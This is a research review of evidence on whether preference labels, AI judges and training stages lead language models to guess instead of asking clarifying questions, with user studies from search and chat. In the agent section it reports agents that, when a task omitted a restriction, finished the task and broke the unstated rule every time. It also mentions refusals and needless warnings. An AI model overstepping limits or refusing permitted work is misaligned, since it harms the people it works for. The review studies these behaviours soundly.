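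The regression also doesn't establish that asking a question caused a reply to lose. The models that wrote these replies in 2022 were weak by current standards, and a model that failed to understand a request may have asked a clumsy question. But Movva and colleagues point out that a model can learn an association from preference data whether or not it is causal. If questions usually lose because they are clumsy, a reward model might learn to penalize good questions too. The researchers list this as a risk of training on HH-RLHF, where a model might learn to avoid any uncertainty instead of helping where it can.

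The quality of the labels is also in doubt. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) cites tests in which a reward model trained on HH-RLHF scored below 55% on difficult chat comparisons, where guessing would score 50%. The researchers who ran those tests attributed the low score to noise in the labels. Random mistakes by raters would pull any measured preference toward an even split, which is another reason the true effect could be larger than the measured one.

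A more direct test would take requests known to lack important information and ask people to choose between a good clarifying question and a good attempted answer to each. Repeating the test with requests that contain all the necessary information would show whether raters dislike questions in general or only unnecessary ones.

### What the instructions reward

The datasets may differ partly because developers gave their raters different instructions. In the instructions described earlier, no developer told raters to rate clarifying questions lower, but the detailed rules can still lead raters to prefer an attempted answer.

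OpenAI's contractors labeled 7.9% of the prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model as ambiguous. That is far below the 23% of OpenAssistant requests that GPT-4 classified as critically underspecified, although the two figures use different definitions and the contractors could skip very unclear tasks. OpenAI asked the contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labeling training data, but to do the reverse in the final evaluation.

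Several rules in the evaluation instructions that Ouyang and colleagues published apply to ambiguous requests, and they don't all favor the same reply. A helpful output answers the question the user meant to ask, "even if they mis-asked it". It shouldn't invent context the user didn't supply or assume that "football" means American football. In borderline cases, evaluators were to choose the output they would rather receive from a customer assistant trying to help them.

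The rule against inventing context counts against answering the request for parking near 72nd St with the list of Manhattan garages. The rule about answering what the user meant could count in the list's favor if the evaluator thinks the user obviously meant Manhattan. The rule about asking for clarification probably doesn't apply, because it covers only instructions that are too confusing, and the parking request is easy to read.

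NVIDIA instructed raters for HelpSteer2-Preference to give priority to how well a reply follows instructions, then to correctness, formatting and clarity. If one reply follows all the instructions and the other doesn't follow them, raters should mark the first "much better", the strongest verdict. Taken literally, this rule counts against a clarifying question, because it hasn't yet done anything the user asked for.

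Two other rules in the same document are more favorable. Raters should prefer a reply that expresses uncertainty when a question has no definite answer, and they should prefer the shorter reply when two replies are otherwise tied. But the ranking rules don't mention clarifying questions, so raters had to decide for themselves whether asking one counts as expressing uncertainty or as failing to follow instructions.

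Wang and colleagues' 2025 instructions for HelpSteer3-Preference tell annotators that a clarifying question can be the best reply and that a reply addressing an ambiguity should generally be preferred. Annotators also have a box to check when a reply should have addressed an ambiguity and didn't, but they may check it only if the omission makes the reply confusing or misleading, and not if the reply "follows a natural interpretation of the prompt that can be clearly understood".

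This exception covers many attempted answers. Manhattan is a natural interpretation of the parking request, and a list of garages there is easy to understand, so an annotator shouldn't check the box. The rule makes sense when nearly everyone shares the natural interpretation, as in the earlier example where 95% of users meant the same thing. But with a 60/40 split, annotators won't penalize a guess either, because the interpretation that 60% of users intended will also seem natural to them.

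Raters who share a background may be especially likely to overlook a second meaning of a request. All the annotators for NVIDIA's earlier dataset, *HelpSteer2* (2024), were in the United States. They may all interpret a request about "football" or "the president" the same way and agree strongly on an answer that would be useless to someone in another country. No one could then tell from the labels that the request was ambiguous.

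### When raters split over the meaning

Raters sometimes read a request in different ways, and their disagreement is evidence that the request is underspecified. Developers often discard this evidence. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues removed 10% of the tasks because the annotators' verdicts were too far apart, and a further 22% because the average verdict was close to zero.

Zhang and Choi, who had earlier suggested that single-turn labels discourage clarifying questions, also worked on *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which examines the individual labels behind two datasets. HelpSteer2 has three to five annotators for each of its 12,000 pairs, and MultiPref has four for each of its 10,000. After the researchers set aside cases where people had at most a slight preference, annotators still disagreed about the better reply in 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs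 and 39% of MultiPref pairs.

The researchers read samples of the disagreements and sorted them by cause, allowing more than one cause per pair. Underspecified requests accounted for 20% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 22% in HelpSteer2. Length was the most common cause, at 38% and 44%. Three of the researchers labeled 50 new disagreements from each dataset to check the categories, and they agreed only moderately, so these percentages are rough.

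Multiplying the figures suggests that annotators disagreed over an underspecified request in about 8% of all pairs in MultiPref and 5% in HelpSteer2. The share of underspecified requests could be higher, since these figures count only pairs on which the annotators disagreed.

Zhang and colleagues used the category for pairs in which each reply answers a different valid reading of the request, so these percentages don't directly show how clarifying questions fare. In their example, a user tells the assistant to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One reply introduces itself as a server and describes its strengths, while the other imitates the server's command prompt. A clarifying question might have prevented the disagreement, but both replies attempted an answer, so the annotators couldn't choose one that asked.

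What happens to these disagreements during training is more revealing. Developers commonly give each pair the label that most of its raters chose, which exaggerates whatever preference the raters have. Suppose each rater independently has an 80% chance of choosing the attempted answer over a clarifying question. With three raters, the attempted answer wins the majority vote with a probability of

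$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$$

If a reward model were trained on majority labels, the attempted answer would therefore win about 90% of its training comparisons, and the best-fitting score gap would grow from 1.39 to about 2.15. Training on every individual label would avoid this exaggeration.

The reward models that Zhang and colleagues tested scored two replies almost as far apart when people disagreed about them as when they agreed. One model was trained on combined labels to predict HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores, which run from 1 to 5. Its scores for the two replies differed by an average of 1.57 points on pairs where no annotator rejected the majority's choice. The average difference was 1.34 points on pairs where different annotators strongly preferred opposite replies, and 0.86 on pairs that most annotators considered a tie.

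The researchers also checked whether a small difference between two replies' scores predicts that people will disagree about them. Reward models that give each reply a single score did slightly worse than guessing at identifying pairs with strong disagreement, even when trained on every annotator's label.

If the reward model scores one of several competing readings well above the others, the assistant learns to answer under that reading, and the score doesn't reflect that a large minority of users wanted something else.

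A reward model that predicts how likely annotators are to give a reply each mark from 1 to 5, instead of a single score, was better at identifying strong disagreements in HelpSteer2. A reply with a good chance of getting both a 1 and a 5 is probably divisive. On the same scale, where guessing scores 0.5, this model scored 0.648, compared with 0.48 to 0.49 for the single-score models. A developer could use it to find requests where raters should see a clarifying question among the options, although raters would disagree about many of these because of the replies' length or style.

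### How AI judges score a question

Developers increasingly use language models in place of human raters, both to compare finished assistants and to produce training data. UltraFeedback and Nectar, two large preference datasets, rely on GPT-4's judgments. If AI judges undervalue clarifying questions, new assistants trained on their judgments can learn to undervalue them too, even if no human rater was involved.

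Zhang and colleagues first tested whether an AI judge detects when a comparison is contentious, and it doesn't seem to. With a standard judging prompt, it picked a winner in 73% of the MultiPref pairs on which people agreed and in 76% of those on which they strongly disagreed. An ideal judge would have declared many more ties in the second group.

They then looked at how an AI judge scores different ways of handling an underspecified request. The requests came from CocoNot, a test set of requests that an assistant shouldn't simply carry out as written. The researchers kept only the replies from Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B that CocoNot's own evaluation had accepted as appropriate. GPT-4o sorted these into replies that covered several readings of the request and replies that asked for clarification. The judge scored each reply separately out of ten.

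Answers that covered multiple readings averaged 8.48, and clarifying replies averaged 6.94. Because CocoNot had accepted both kinds as appropriate, Zhang and colleagues interpret the gap as a bias toward one valid strategy over another.

The comparison leaves out answers that assume a single reading, so it can't show whether the judge would prefer such a guess to a question, as we would expect if the argument about single-reply comparisons is right. A judge could rank answers that cover several readings first, questions second and guesses last, and still produce these two averages.

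The preference for answers that cover several readings may also be partly justified, since such an answer can be the best choice when a request has only two readings, as in the earlier worked example. The averages don't separate requests by number of readings.

How the replies were sorted could also have affected the result. The sorting prompt put requests for clarification in a category called "Refusal", defined as replies in which the assistant can't completely fulfill an unclear request and asks for more information. Some of these replies may have devoted more words to what the assistant couldn't do than to a useful question. A judge might score "I can't help without more details" lower than "Which city are you in?", but the average combines both kinds of reply.

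A second test used WildBench, a benchmark that takes prompts from real conversations and has an AI judge score the replies. Zhang and colleagues used their reward model that predicts marks from 1 to 5 to rank the prompts by how divisive they were likely to be, then read the top 50. Eight were underspecified. In six of those, one of the assistants asked for clarification, and that reply lost in five of the six.

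Six cases are far too few to support a general conclusion. If the judge had chosen by flipping a coin, clarifying replies would still have lost at least five of the six comparisons about 11% of the time. The cases also weren't chosen at random. Zhang and colleagues selected prompts whose replies seemed likely to get either the lowest or the highest mark, so the sample probably includes more than the usual share of clarifying questions that some people would hate.

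One of these prompts shows why the losses are hard to interpret. A user asked for three natural Spanish translations of a vulgar English phrase that hardly makes sense. GPT-4 Turbo noted that the phrase was ambiguous, offered three translations for different contexts and scored 8. Gemini 1.5 began by warning that the phrase was suggestive, asked for clarification and scored 2. The judge may have objected to the question, the warning or the missing translations. The winning reply also acknowledged the ambiguity and gave several options rather than guessing blindly.

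This evidence suggests that AI judges prefer replies that contain an answer, but it comes from older models and includes very few direct comparisons between questions and answers. In all 21 divisive WildBench prompts where one assistant complied and another refused, the same judge preferred the reply that complied. It may favor replies that deliver content of any kind, which would explain why it disfavors both questions and refusals.

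An AI judge might also miss the ambiguity. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that assistants often recognize an ambiguous query when asked about it, but by default answer as if it were fully specified. The paper attributes this to a mismatch between current reward signals and what models know, though its experiments test the assistants' behavior, not the rewards that produced it.

In the paper's experiments, retrieved documents consistently helped models answer questions, but they gave little help in deciding whether a question was ambiguous and sometimes made models less likely to say that it was. A fluent answer might affect a judge in a similar way, by making one reading of the request seem obvious. The paper didn't test this, but a simple test would be to ask a judge whether a request is ambiguous before and after showing it an answer.

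Giving every clarifying question a bonus to correct the bias would also reward questions from conversations that go badly. When Ta and colleagues scored whole dialogues, the reasoning model K2-Think V2 often worked out what the user meant, but took so many turns and words that its overall score was strongly negative. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason at length before replying, came close to the best possible score. A judge that sees only one clarifying question from each model can't reliably tell which conversation will go well.

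## What preference training does to the questions models ask

In *Grounding Gaps*, Shaikh and colleagues used models from 2023 to test whether preference training changes how models ask questions. Assistants have changed a great deal since, so the measured rates are out of date, but the experiment is still useful because it separates the effects of one stage of training from those of another.

### Replaying one side of a conversation

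The researchers started with 300 written conversations between people, 100 from each of three collections. In one, crowdworkers who had completed a tutorial on emotional support talked to someone with a problem. In another, teachers gave English lessons in a chatroom. In the third, one person tried to persuade another to donate to charity.

Whenever it was the supporter's, teacher's or persuader's turn, a model received the real conversation so far and a brief instruction, such as to play a therapist, and wrote the next message. On the next turn, the conversation it received included the human expert's actual message, not its own. Every model message therefore has a human counterpart written after the same conversation.

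GPT-4 then labeled clarifications, follow-up questions and acknowledgments such as "I see" in the messages. Its labels matched the researchers' own well, but their test set contained only 32 clarifications.

GPT-3.5, which powered ChatGPT at the time, produced 77.5% fewer of these acts than the human experts. That figure averages the gaps for follow-ups (64.3%), acknowledgments (83.4%) and clarifications (84.8%). It is an imperfect measure of how often the model asks questions, because it includes acknowledgments, which aren't questions and were counted only when a message did nothing else.

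Teachers asked for clarification in 3.8% of their messages and GPT-3.5 in 0.6%. GPT-3.5 never asked for it in the emotional support or persuasion conversations, though the persuaders rarely did either (0.3%). GPT-3.5 asked about as many follow-up questions as the teachers (11.6% against 12.0%) but far fewer than the emotional supporters (10.8% against 27.9%). The follow-up counts matter here because Shaikh and colleagues define clarification so narrowly that many clarifying questions count as follow-ups.

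A model could also ask often enough but at the wrong moments. To measure this, the researchers used Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

For clarifications, *p*ₒ is the share of turns on which the model and the person either both clarified or both did not. *p*ₑ is the share on which they would match by chance, given how often each clarifies. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The kappa figures below are multiplied by 100, as in the paper.

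When an act is rare, kappa is very sensitive to how often the person and the model perform it on the same turns. Suppose a person clarifies on 30 turns out of 1,000 and a model on 20. If ten of those turns coincide, kappa is about 39. If only three coincide, it is about 10, although the model has clarified just as often.

GPT-3.5's average kappa for clarification was 0.23, which is practically chance. For comparison, the researchers had pairs of counselors independently write the next message in 50 of the support conversations. The counselors' kappa was 48, but only four of their 100 messages were clarifications, so that number is very uncertain.

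### Before and after preference training

OpenAI doesn't release its models from the intermediate stages of training, so Shaikh and colleagues trained an open model, Mistral 7B, themselves. During supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learned to imitate example conversations from a dataset called UltraChat, and they saved ten copies of it at even intervals. Starting from the copy that agreed best with the human supporters, they then applied DPO with the UltraFeedback preference pairs and saved ten more copies. They replayed the emotional support conversations with each copy.

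Agreement, measured by kappa, showed no trend during SFT but fell as DPO training went on. The correlation between kappa and the number of DPO steps was −0.78 for clarifications, −0.70 for follow-ups and −0.89 for acknowledgments, where −1 would be a perfectly steady decline.

They also tested the Archangel models, a public set of Llama 7B models trained on human feedback data, including Anthropic's HH-RLHF. Some used DPO and others used PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The table shows the results for emotional support.

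| Model | Messages with a clarification (%) | Kappa for clarification | Messages with a follow-up (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human supporters | 3.05 | 48.5 | 27.9 |
| Mistral after SFT | 0.47 | 12.4 | 20.0 |
| Mistral after SFT and DPO | 0.93 | 9.8 | 16.0 |
| Llama before any fine-tuning | 3.01 | 14.5 | 15.6 |
| Llama after SFT | 2.24 | 14.4 | 15.2 |
| Llama after SFT and DPO | 2.11 | 5.2 | 11.2 |
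| Llama after SFT and PPO | 2.58 | 6.5 | 12.1 |

Mistral's clarifications rose from 0.47% of messages before DPO to 0.93% after, or from about five to about ten in a sample of roughly 1,100 supporter messages. The margins of error are 0.5 and 0.8 points, so the ranges overlap and the rise could be chance. The timing of the clarifications got worse, but there is no clear sign that the model clarified less often.

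The Llama results are similar. DPO and PPO cut kappa for clarification by more than half, while the clarification rate barely changed. The paper reports that PPO reduced the three acts by an average of 7%, but that average includes a 15% increase in clarifications.

Follow-up questions are the better evidence that preference training reduces questions. They fell by about a quarter with DPO and a fifth with PPO in the Llama models, and by a fifth in Mistral. Some may have been requests for information the supporter needed, but many follow-ups in these conversations just keep a person talking, so the totals don't show how many useful questions disappeared.

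The evidence that Mistral's timing declined also comes from a single training run. Ten copies from one run resemble each other more than ten separately trained models would, so the correlation looks more certain than it is. And the researchers began DPO from the copy with the best agreement. Part of that copy's advantage was probably luck, so some decline was likely even if DPO had no effect.

A bigger gap in the argument is that every model in the experiment trained either on single-reply comparisons or on none. If DPO worsens timing, the reason could be that raters couldn't see the next turn, that they liked long answers, or that few comparisons involved emotional support. Separating these explanations would require training the same model on labels that raters gave after seeing more of the conversation.

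### Questions in the training data

In UltraFeedback, Shaikh and colleagues found at least one question in 13.77% of the preferred replies and 18.35% of the rejected ones. If the two replies in a pair contained questions independently of each other, a reply with a question would be preferred to one without about 42% of the time. This is a somewhat stronger bias against questions than in HH-RLHF, where the figure for clarifying questions is 46.5%.

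These labels came from GPT-4, not from human raters. The count also includes every kind of question, even "Would you like another example?" at the end of a full answer or a character's question in a story. It doesn't control for length or quality, so weaker replies may have contained more questions.

The SFT data may also be part of why models ask few questions, since only 11.83% of the UltraChat samples have an assistant message that contains a question. The flat trend during SFT doesn't rule this out, because every copy learned from the same data. A fair test would vary the number of questions in that data.

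Two later papers come closer to such a test. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model and a Qwen model on conversations that included clarifying questions. Both became more than 10 percentage points better at choosing whether to ask or answer, and they handled clear requests almost as well as before. This supports the idea that scarce examples are part of the problem, and that adding examples can fix much of it without preference labels.

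*Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on artificial multi-turn conversations lowered GPT-4o's score on a writing task from 0.51 to 0.47 and Qwen 2.5's from 0.50 to 0.46. Training GPT-4o on real brainstorming sessions and meetings raised its score to 0.57, and reinforcement learning raised Qwen's to 0.65. But these scores measure the finished writing, and a model can learn when to ask without learning what to ask or how to use the answer well. *Clarification Is Not Enough* found that answers often remained wrong even after the model had correctly chosen to ask.

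The habit of answering may start even earlier. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that models tend to follow instructions before anyone trains them to, probably because their training text contains so many instructional articles. The Llama results are some evidence against this, since even before any fine-tuning the model clarified about as often as people did. But it was continuing a conversation in which a human supporter had already asked questions, and imitating those is much easier than asking a question in reply to a stranger's first message.

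Developers usually give an assistant a system prompt, a set of instructions that the user doesn't see, and this also affects how often it asks questions. When *Grounding Gaps* added one telling GPT-3.5 to ask clarifying and follow-up questions without overdoing it, follow-ups in the support conversations rose from 10.8% of messages to 42.3%, well above the human rate. Clarifications rose from none to 1.2%, but kappa for clarification was slightly below zero, so they came at times when the human supporters didn't ask. In these experiments, a few sentences of instruction changed the rate of questions far more than DPO did, but they didn't teach the model when to ask.

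### How often assistants ask in chats

GPT-4 mostly answered underspecified requests in tests by Herlihy and colleagues. For *Navigating Rifts*, Shaikh and colleagues analyzed real users' conversations, about 55,000 from WildChat (a public collection of chats with OpenAI models) and 13,000 from Microsoft's Bing Chat. A smaller OpenAI model labeled each message. The assistants clarified in 2% of their turns, while users clarified something the assistant had said in 6% of theirs.

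People playing the assistant in the study's third collection also asked for clarification in 2% of turns, which makes the chatbots' 2% less damning. But users asked 15.6 times as many follow-ups as the chatbots did, and only 1.7 times as many as human assistants did. The chatbots also gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of turns, compared with 5% for people. Some of these long replies probably answer several readings of the request at once.

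Averages over all turns include many requests that need no question, so the same researchers built a test called RIFTS from 1,740 first messages in WildChat. They used a model they had trained to predict, from the first message alone, whether the user would later have to correct or clarify something. If it predicted that the user would, the assistant was supposed to ask for clarification. In those cases, seven models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, asked only 2% to 3% of the time on average.

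RIFTS is a rough test, however. The predictions had an AUC of only 0.61, not far above guessing. Some of the messages clearly need a clarifying question, such as "I need to remove a heart", which could be about surgery or photo editing, but others have a good general answer, such as "What causes tailbone pain?"

*Knowing but Not Showing* tested models on factual questions that people had already identified as ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. The Claude 3.5 models asked clarifying questions most often, in up to about 5% of cases. When asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, most models said yes for 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones, but they also said yes for many clear ones, so part of that apparent awareness is a bias toward saying yes. The models were also told to answer the question, which may have discouraged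 them from asking for clarification.

More recent models still seldom ask. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, November 2026) examined 5,000 real queries to a commercial assistant, over half of which lacked critical information. The seven models in the study, which ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, asked about fewer than 11% of the incomplete queries, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. The paper attributes this to training on single turns and rewards for direct answers, but the researchers didn't test that explanation.

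*Wrong with Confidence* (2026), another paper from the same month, found a much higher rate. Given factual questions with the subject removed, five models asked for clarification or refused in 33.7% of cases. The rate is probably higher partly because it includes refusals, and partly because a question with no subject gives a model little to guess from. When the models answered, they were wrong 52% of the time, compared with 39% for the complete questions.

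Recent models can detect missing information when the gap is obvious, but they usually guess when a plausible answer is available. Both the argument about single-reply comparisons and most of the rival explanations predict this.

### Agents and the software around them

Guessing can do more damage when a model works as an agent, running commands or editing files instead of only replying. An agent might spend an hour building the wrong thing. An agent's harness, the software that supplies the model's instructions and tools and controls what information it receives, influences how often the agent asks clarifying questions.

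For *Ambig-SWE* (2025), Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o remove much of the detail from 500 software problems. Coding agents didn't ask about the missing details unless their instructions explicitly encouraged it. When the instructions required them to consult a simulated user, their results improved by as much as 74%. With encouragement, Claude Sonnet 4 could tell incomplete problems from complete ones 89% of the time, but most other models did this poorly. *CONTRA* (2026), which covers coding agents built on the newer models GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, reports that methods letting the model decide whether to ask still often miss necessary questions.

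The best evidence on harnesses is *AM-Bench*, by Huang, Li and colleagues (2026). They wrote six incomplete versions of each of 48 computer tasks, then ran five models in each of four harnesses. The table shows the percentage of runs on incomplete tasks in which the agent asked for information or permission.

| Model | Codex | NanoBot | NullClaw | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12.6 | 9.5 | 33.0 | 8.7 |
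| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.9 | 13.4 | 47.3 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.2 | 4.6 | 10.0 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.1 | 9.6 | 10.5 | 19.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 11.7 | 10.4 | 32.1 | 5.9 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro asked a clarifying question in 47.3% of runs in one harness and 3.0% in another. Its training was the same in both, so preference labels can't explain the difference. Most of the variation between harnesses comes from one of them, NullClaw. Without it, the harness averages range only from 8.5% to 10.7%, and the choice of model matters more than the choice of harness. GPT-5.6 Sol asked most often in OpenClaw, so NullClaw doesn't make every model ask more.

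Agents also asked more often when the goal was missing (31.8% of runs) than when the task left out a restriction, such as which files they weren't allowed to open (4.9%). When a restriction was missing, they usually finished the task, and they broke the unstated rule every time they did. An agent has a reason to stop when it doesn't know what to produce, but it can keep working without knowing about a restriction.

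Developers can also train models to ask. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on about 500,000 sessions with the coding agent Claude Code. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic warns that product features such as Plan Mode may affect the numbers and that some of the questions may be unnecessary. Only 13% of Claude's stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches.

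Models from different developers differ widely in how often they ask questions when they have an easy way to do so. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), which used seven simulated office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The contrast was similar in *LHAW* (2026), a test built on long tasks, where an AI judge flagged GPT-5.2 for asking too much in 38% of the runs in which the model asked a question, while the Gemini models were the most likely to ask too little.

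If single-reply comparisons push every model toward answering instead of asking, some developers have evidently found ways to counteract this. But the model that asked more questions didn't get better results in the office tasks. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 3% of sessions, while Claude, which asked less than half as often, succeeded in 11%. The models differ in too many other ways to attribute the difference to the questions.

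## Whether people in whole conversations want to be asked

Raters who prefer a direct answer over a clarifying question may be right. To find out, researchers need to observe people who deal with the question themselves and then use the system's next reply.

### The case that raters are right

A clarifying question takes up the user's time and attention before they get anything in return. Often the missing detail hardly matters. Someone who asks for a birthday message without mentioning the tone will probably be happy with a warm one, and a question about tone would only delay it. Some questions are useless because the user has already answered them or doesn't know the answer.

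Users can also correct a wrong guess. The earlier worked example gave an answer to the wrong reading a value of 0, as if the user then gave up. Suppose instead that the user explains what they meant and gets a second answer. Let *p* be the share of users whose meaning the guess matches, *v* the average value of an answer after the user has explained, *c* the cost of dealing with a question, and *d* the cost of reading a wrong answer and correcting it. The average values are then

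$$\text{guess} = p + (1-p)(v-d), \qquad \text{question} = v - c$$

and guessing is better whenever

$$d < \frac{c + p(1-v)}{1-p}$$

With the earlier figures (*p* = 0.6, *v* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.1), the right-hand side is 0.4, so asking is better only if correcting a guess is more than four times as burdensome as answering a question. If each lowers the value by 0.1, the guess is worth 0.92 and the question 0.8. This reverses the result of the simpler example, in which asking was better whenever *c* was below 0.3. The guess now does better because every user has to deal with a question, but only the 40% whose meaning the assistant missed have to correct a guess. A rater could therefore think carefully about the whole conversation and still choose the guess.

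This assumes users notice when the guess is wrong. A driver in Omaha will immediately see that the garages are in Manhattan, but someone following instructions for the wrong version of a program may not find out for an hour. If a share *s* of the users who get a wrong answer notice and correct it, the guess is worth 0.6 + 0.32*s*, so asking is better when *s* is below about 63%.

### Questions above search results

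Much of the evidence on how people react to clarifying questions comes from web search. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, began showing a question above the results for some queries, with up to five answers to click on. *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (Zamani, Mitra and colleagues, 2020) examined 74.6 million occasions when a user saw such a question.

The wording of a question strongly affected how often people clicked. General questions such as "What would you like to know about…?" were among the most common but drew relatively few clicks. More specific ones, such as "Who are you shopping for?", drew many more, and the gap between the best and worst wordings was as large as 500%.

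People were also less likely to click when their query had several distinct meanings (30% below the average click rate) than when it had one meaning with several aspects to explore (52% above). Zamani and colleagues suggest that one meaning usually dominates and the top results already cover it, so people skip the question. This supports the case for guessing, because the likeliest reading of an ambiguous query can still suit most of the people who type it.

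But clicks don't measure how much a question helps. Bing's users clicked more often on questions about long queries, yet *Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction* reports that clarification helps significantly with short, ambiguous queries. The paper and the Bing data both indicate that specific questions work better than generic ones.

Zamani and colleagues also looked for signs of dissatisfaction, such as leaving a result almost immediately or retyping a similar query within minutes. These signs were 16.6% less common in sessions where people used the question than in Bing searches overall. The comparison isn't a fair test of asking, because people chose whether to click and Bing showed no question for many queries. The researchers also say it isn't fully representative.

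Search users can also ignore a clarifying question and go straight to the results, as *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022) notes. A chat assistant that replies only with a question gives the user nothing else to look at, so an unwanted question is probably more annoying in a chat than in a search engine.

### Good and bad questions

In a controlled experiment, Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2023, *Users Meet Clarifying Questions*) found that high-quality questions improved people's search performance and satisfaction. Low-quality and middling questions did harm, and the researchers suggest that people may be better off with no question than with one of these.

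Zou, Sun and colleagues, in *Asking Clarifying Questions*, studied the effect of showing people several questions in a row. They had 89 people use an imitation of Bing to research topics such as a trip to Bellevue, Washington. One group saw no questions, while the other saw one with each search, in a random sequence of good, middling and poor questions. For example, a good question asked which Bellevue the person was interested in, and a poor one asked what they wanted to know about Bellevue Hospital Center in New York.

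The table shows average results for sessions that contained the sequence in the first column.

| Questions in the session | Satisfaction (1–5) | Rated helpful (%) | Session time (seconds) | Correct results saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.33 | 25 | 67 | 1.86 |
| Poor, later poor | 2.97 | 48 | 121 | 2.61 |
| Poor, later good | 3.04 | 56 | 120 | 2.64 |
| Good, later poor | 3.28 | 64 | 115 | 2.49 |
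| Good, later good | 3.33 | 65 | 123 | 2.82 |

People were less satisfied when the questions were poor, especially when the poor questions came first. With good questions, they were only as satisfied as with no questions, although they were much more likely to rate the experience as helpful. Satisfaction varied a lot from person to person, with a standard deviation of about 1.2, so the differences between rows are suggestive at best.

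People who saw good questions found more correct results than people who saw no questions, but took nearly twice as long. Dividing average results by average time gives about 1.4 correct results a minute with good questions and 1.7 without questions. This comparison is somewhat biased against questions, because a session needed at least two searches to show two questions, while a session without questions could end after one.

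Participants clicked an answer about 26% of the time when the question was poor, 66% when it was middling and 63% when it was good. Yet *Users Meet Clarifying Questions* found middling questions harmful, so a developer who judged questions by how often people answer them could keep some that make the experience worse.

Users searched more effectively, were more satisfied and took less time when they were shown only good clarifying questions than when they were shown a question every time. So in chat, a rater who prefers a decent answer to a poor question is probably choosing what the user would have chosen.

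People will answer a surprising number of questions if doing so helps them find what they want. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020), an online system asked people a series of questions to identify a product, and they answered between 11 and 21 on average. Most continued until they reached the product, but some stopped because they were tired or the questions were irrelevant. Between 66% and 84% found the system helpful. People answered far more than the three questions that Herlihy and colleagues allowed before calling it interrogation, though finding a product by elimination is unusual because each answer visibly narrows the search.

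In the same experiment, between 12% and 17% of people's answers contradicted the description of the product they were looking for. This casts doubt on simulations in which users always answer truthfully. It also means that a real user's answer to even a well-chosen question sometimes makes the next reply worse.

### A test with a chat assistant

*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled chat experiment with 180 people recruited online. The assistant drew on the same prepared answers whether or not it asked questions first, unlike in the user study of CollabLLM, an assistant trained on simulated conversations.

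Each participant worked through three everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds, an apartment or a smart lock. Every scenario stated three firm requirements and left three preferences open. The assistant asked half the participants about two of those preferences before giving a recommendation of about 200 words, and gave the other half the recommendation immediately. Two of the three recommendations each person saw contained a deliberate error that broke one of the stated requirements.

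| Measure | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the assistant (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt that the assistant understood what mattered (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Time reading the recommendation (seconds) | 81 | 55 |
| Time evaluating it (seconds) | 81 | 60 |
| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a flawed recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |
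| Requested a different option because of a preference | 19% | 11% |

All these differences were statistically significant. Participants liked being asked, and only 17% agreed that answering the questions took extra effort. But the questions were carefully chosen. The researchers had GPT-5 write three candidates for each preference and kept the one they rated highest. Participants could also answer by choosing between two options. Users might respond less favorably to an assistant that asks them to type out an explanation.

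The questions saved people about 46 seconds of reading and evaluating per decision. This doesn't include the time they spent answering, so asking saved time overall only if people answered both questions in less than about 46 seconds. Some of the saving came from people checking the recommendation less carefully, which isn't necessarily good.

The participants who answered questions accepted more recommendations, both correct and flawed. The gap between the acceptance rates for correct and flawed recommendations was 24 points with questions and 22 without, so the questions made people more willing to accept advice but not noticeably better at telling good advice from bad.

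People were more likely to miss errors in the parts of a decision that the assistant had asked about. In the smart lock scenario, for example, it asked whether the user wanted to install the lock themselves or have someone do it. The recommendation might then follow the user's choice but have the lock arrive in two weeks, when the scenario required installation within one. People accepted 60% of recommendations with this kind of error, compared with 43% when the error concerned something the assistant hadn't asked about. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people may consider a topic settled once they have discussed it, or may look less closely at advice that visibly matches their own choice. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

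Satisfaction therefore doesn't fully measure whether a question helped. A user could feel well understood and still order a lock that arrives too late. A rater who reads the finished conversation and checks the recommendation against the requirements might judge the recommendation more accurately than the user did.

The experiment also makes guessing look worse than it would be with a real assistant. When the assistant didn't ask about a preference, the software picked one of the two options at random, whereas a real assistant would usually pick the one that most people want. Even so, participants requested a different option because of a preference in only 19% of cases. This suggests that people will often accept an assumption about something they left open, although some may have done so only because they never saw the alternative.

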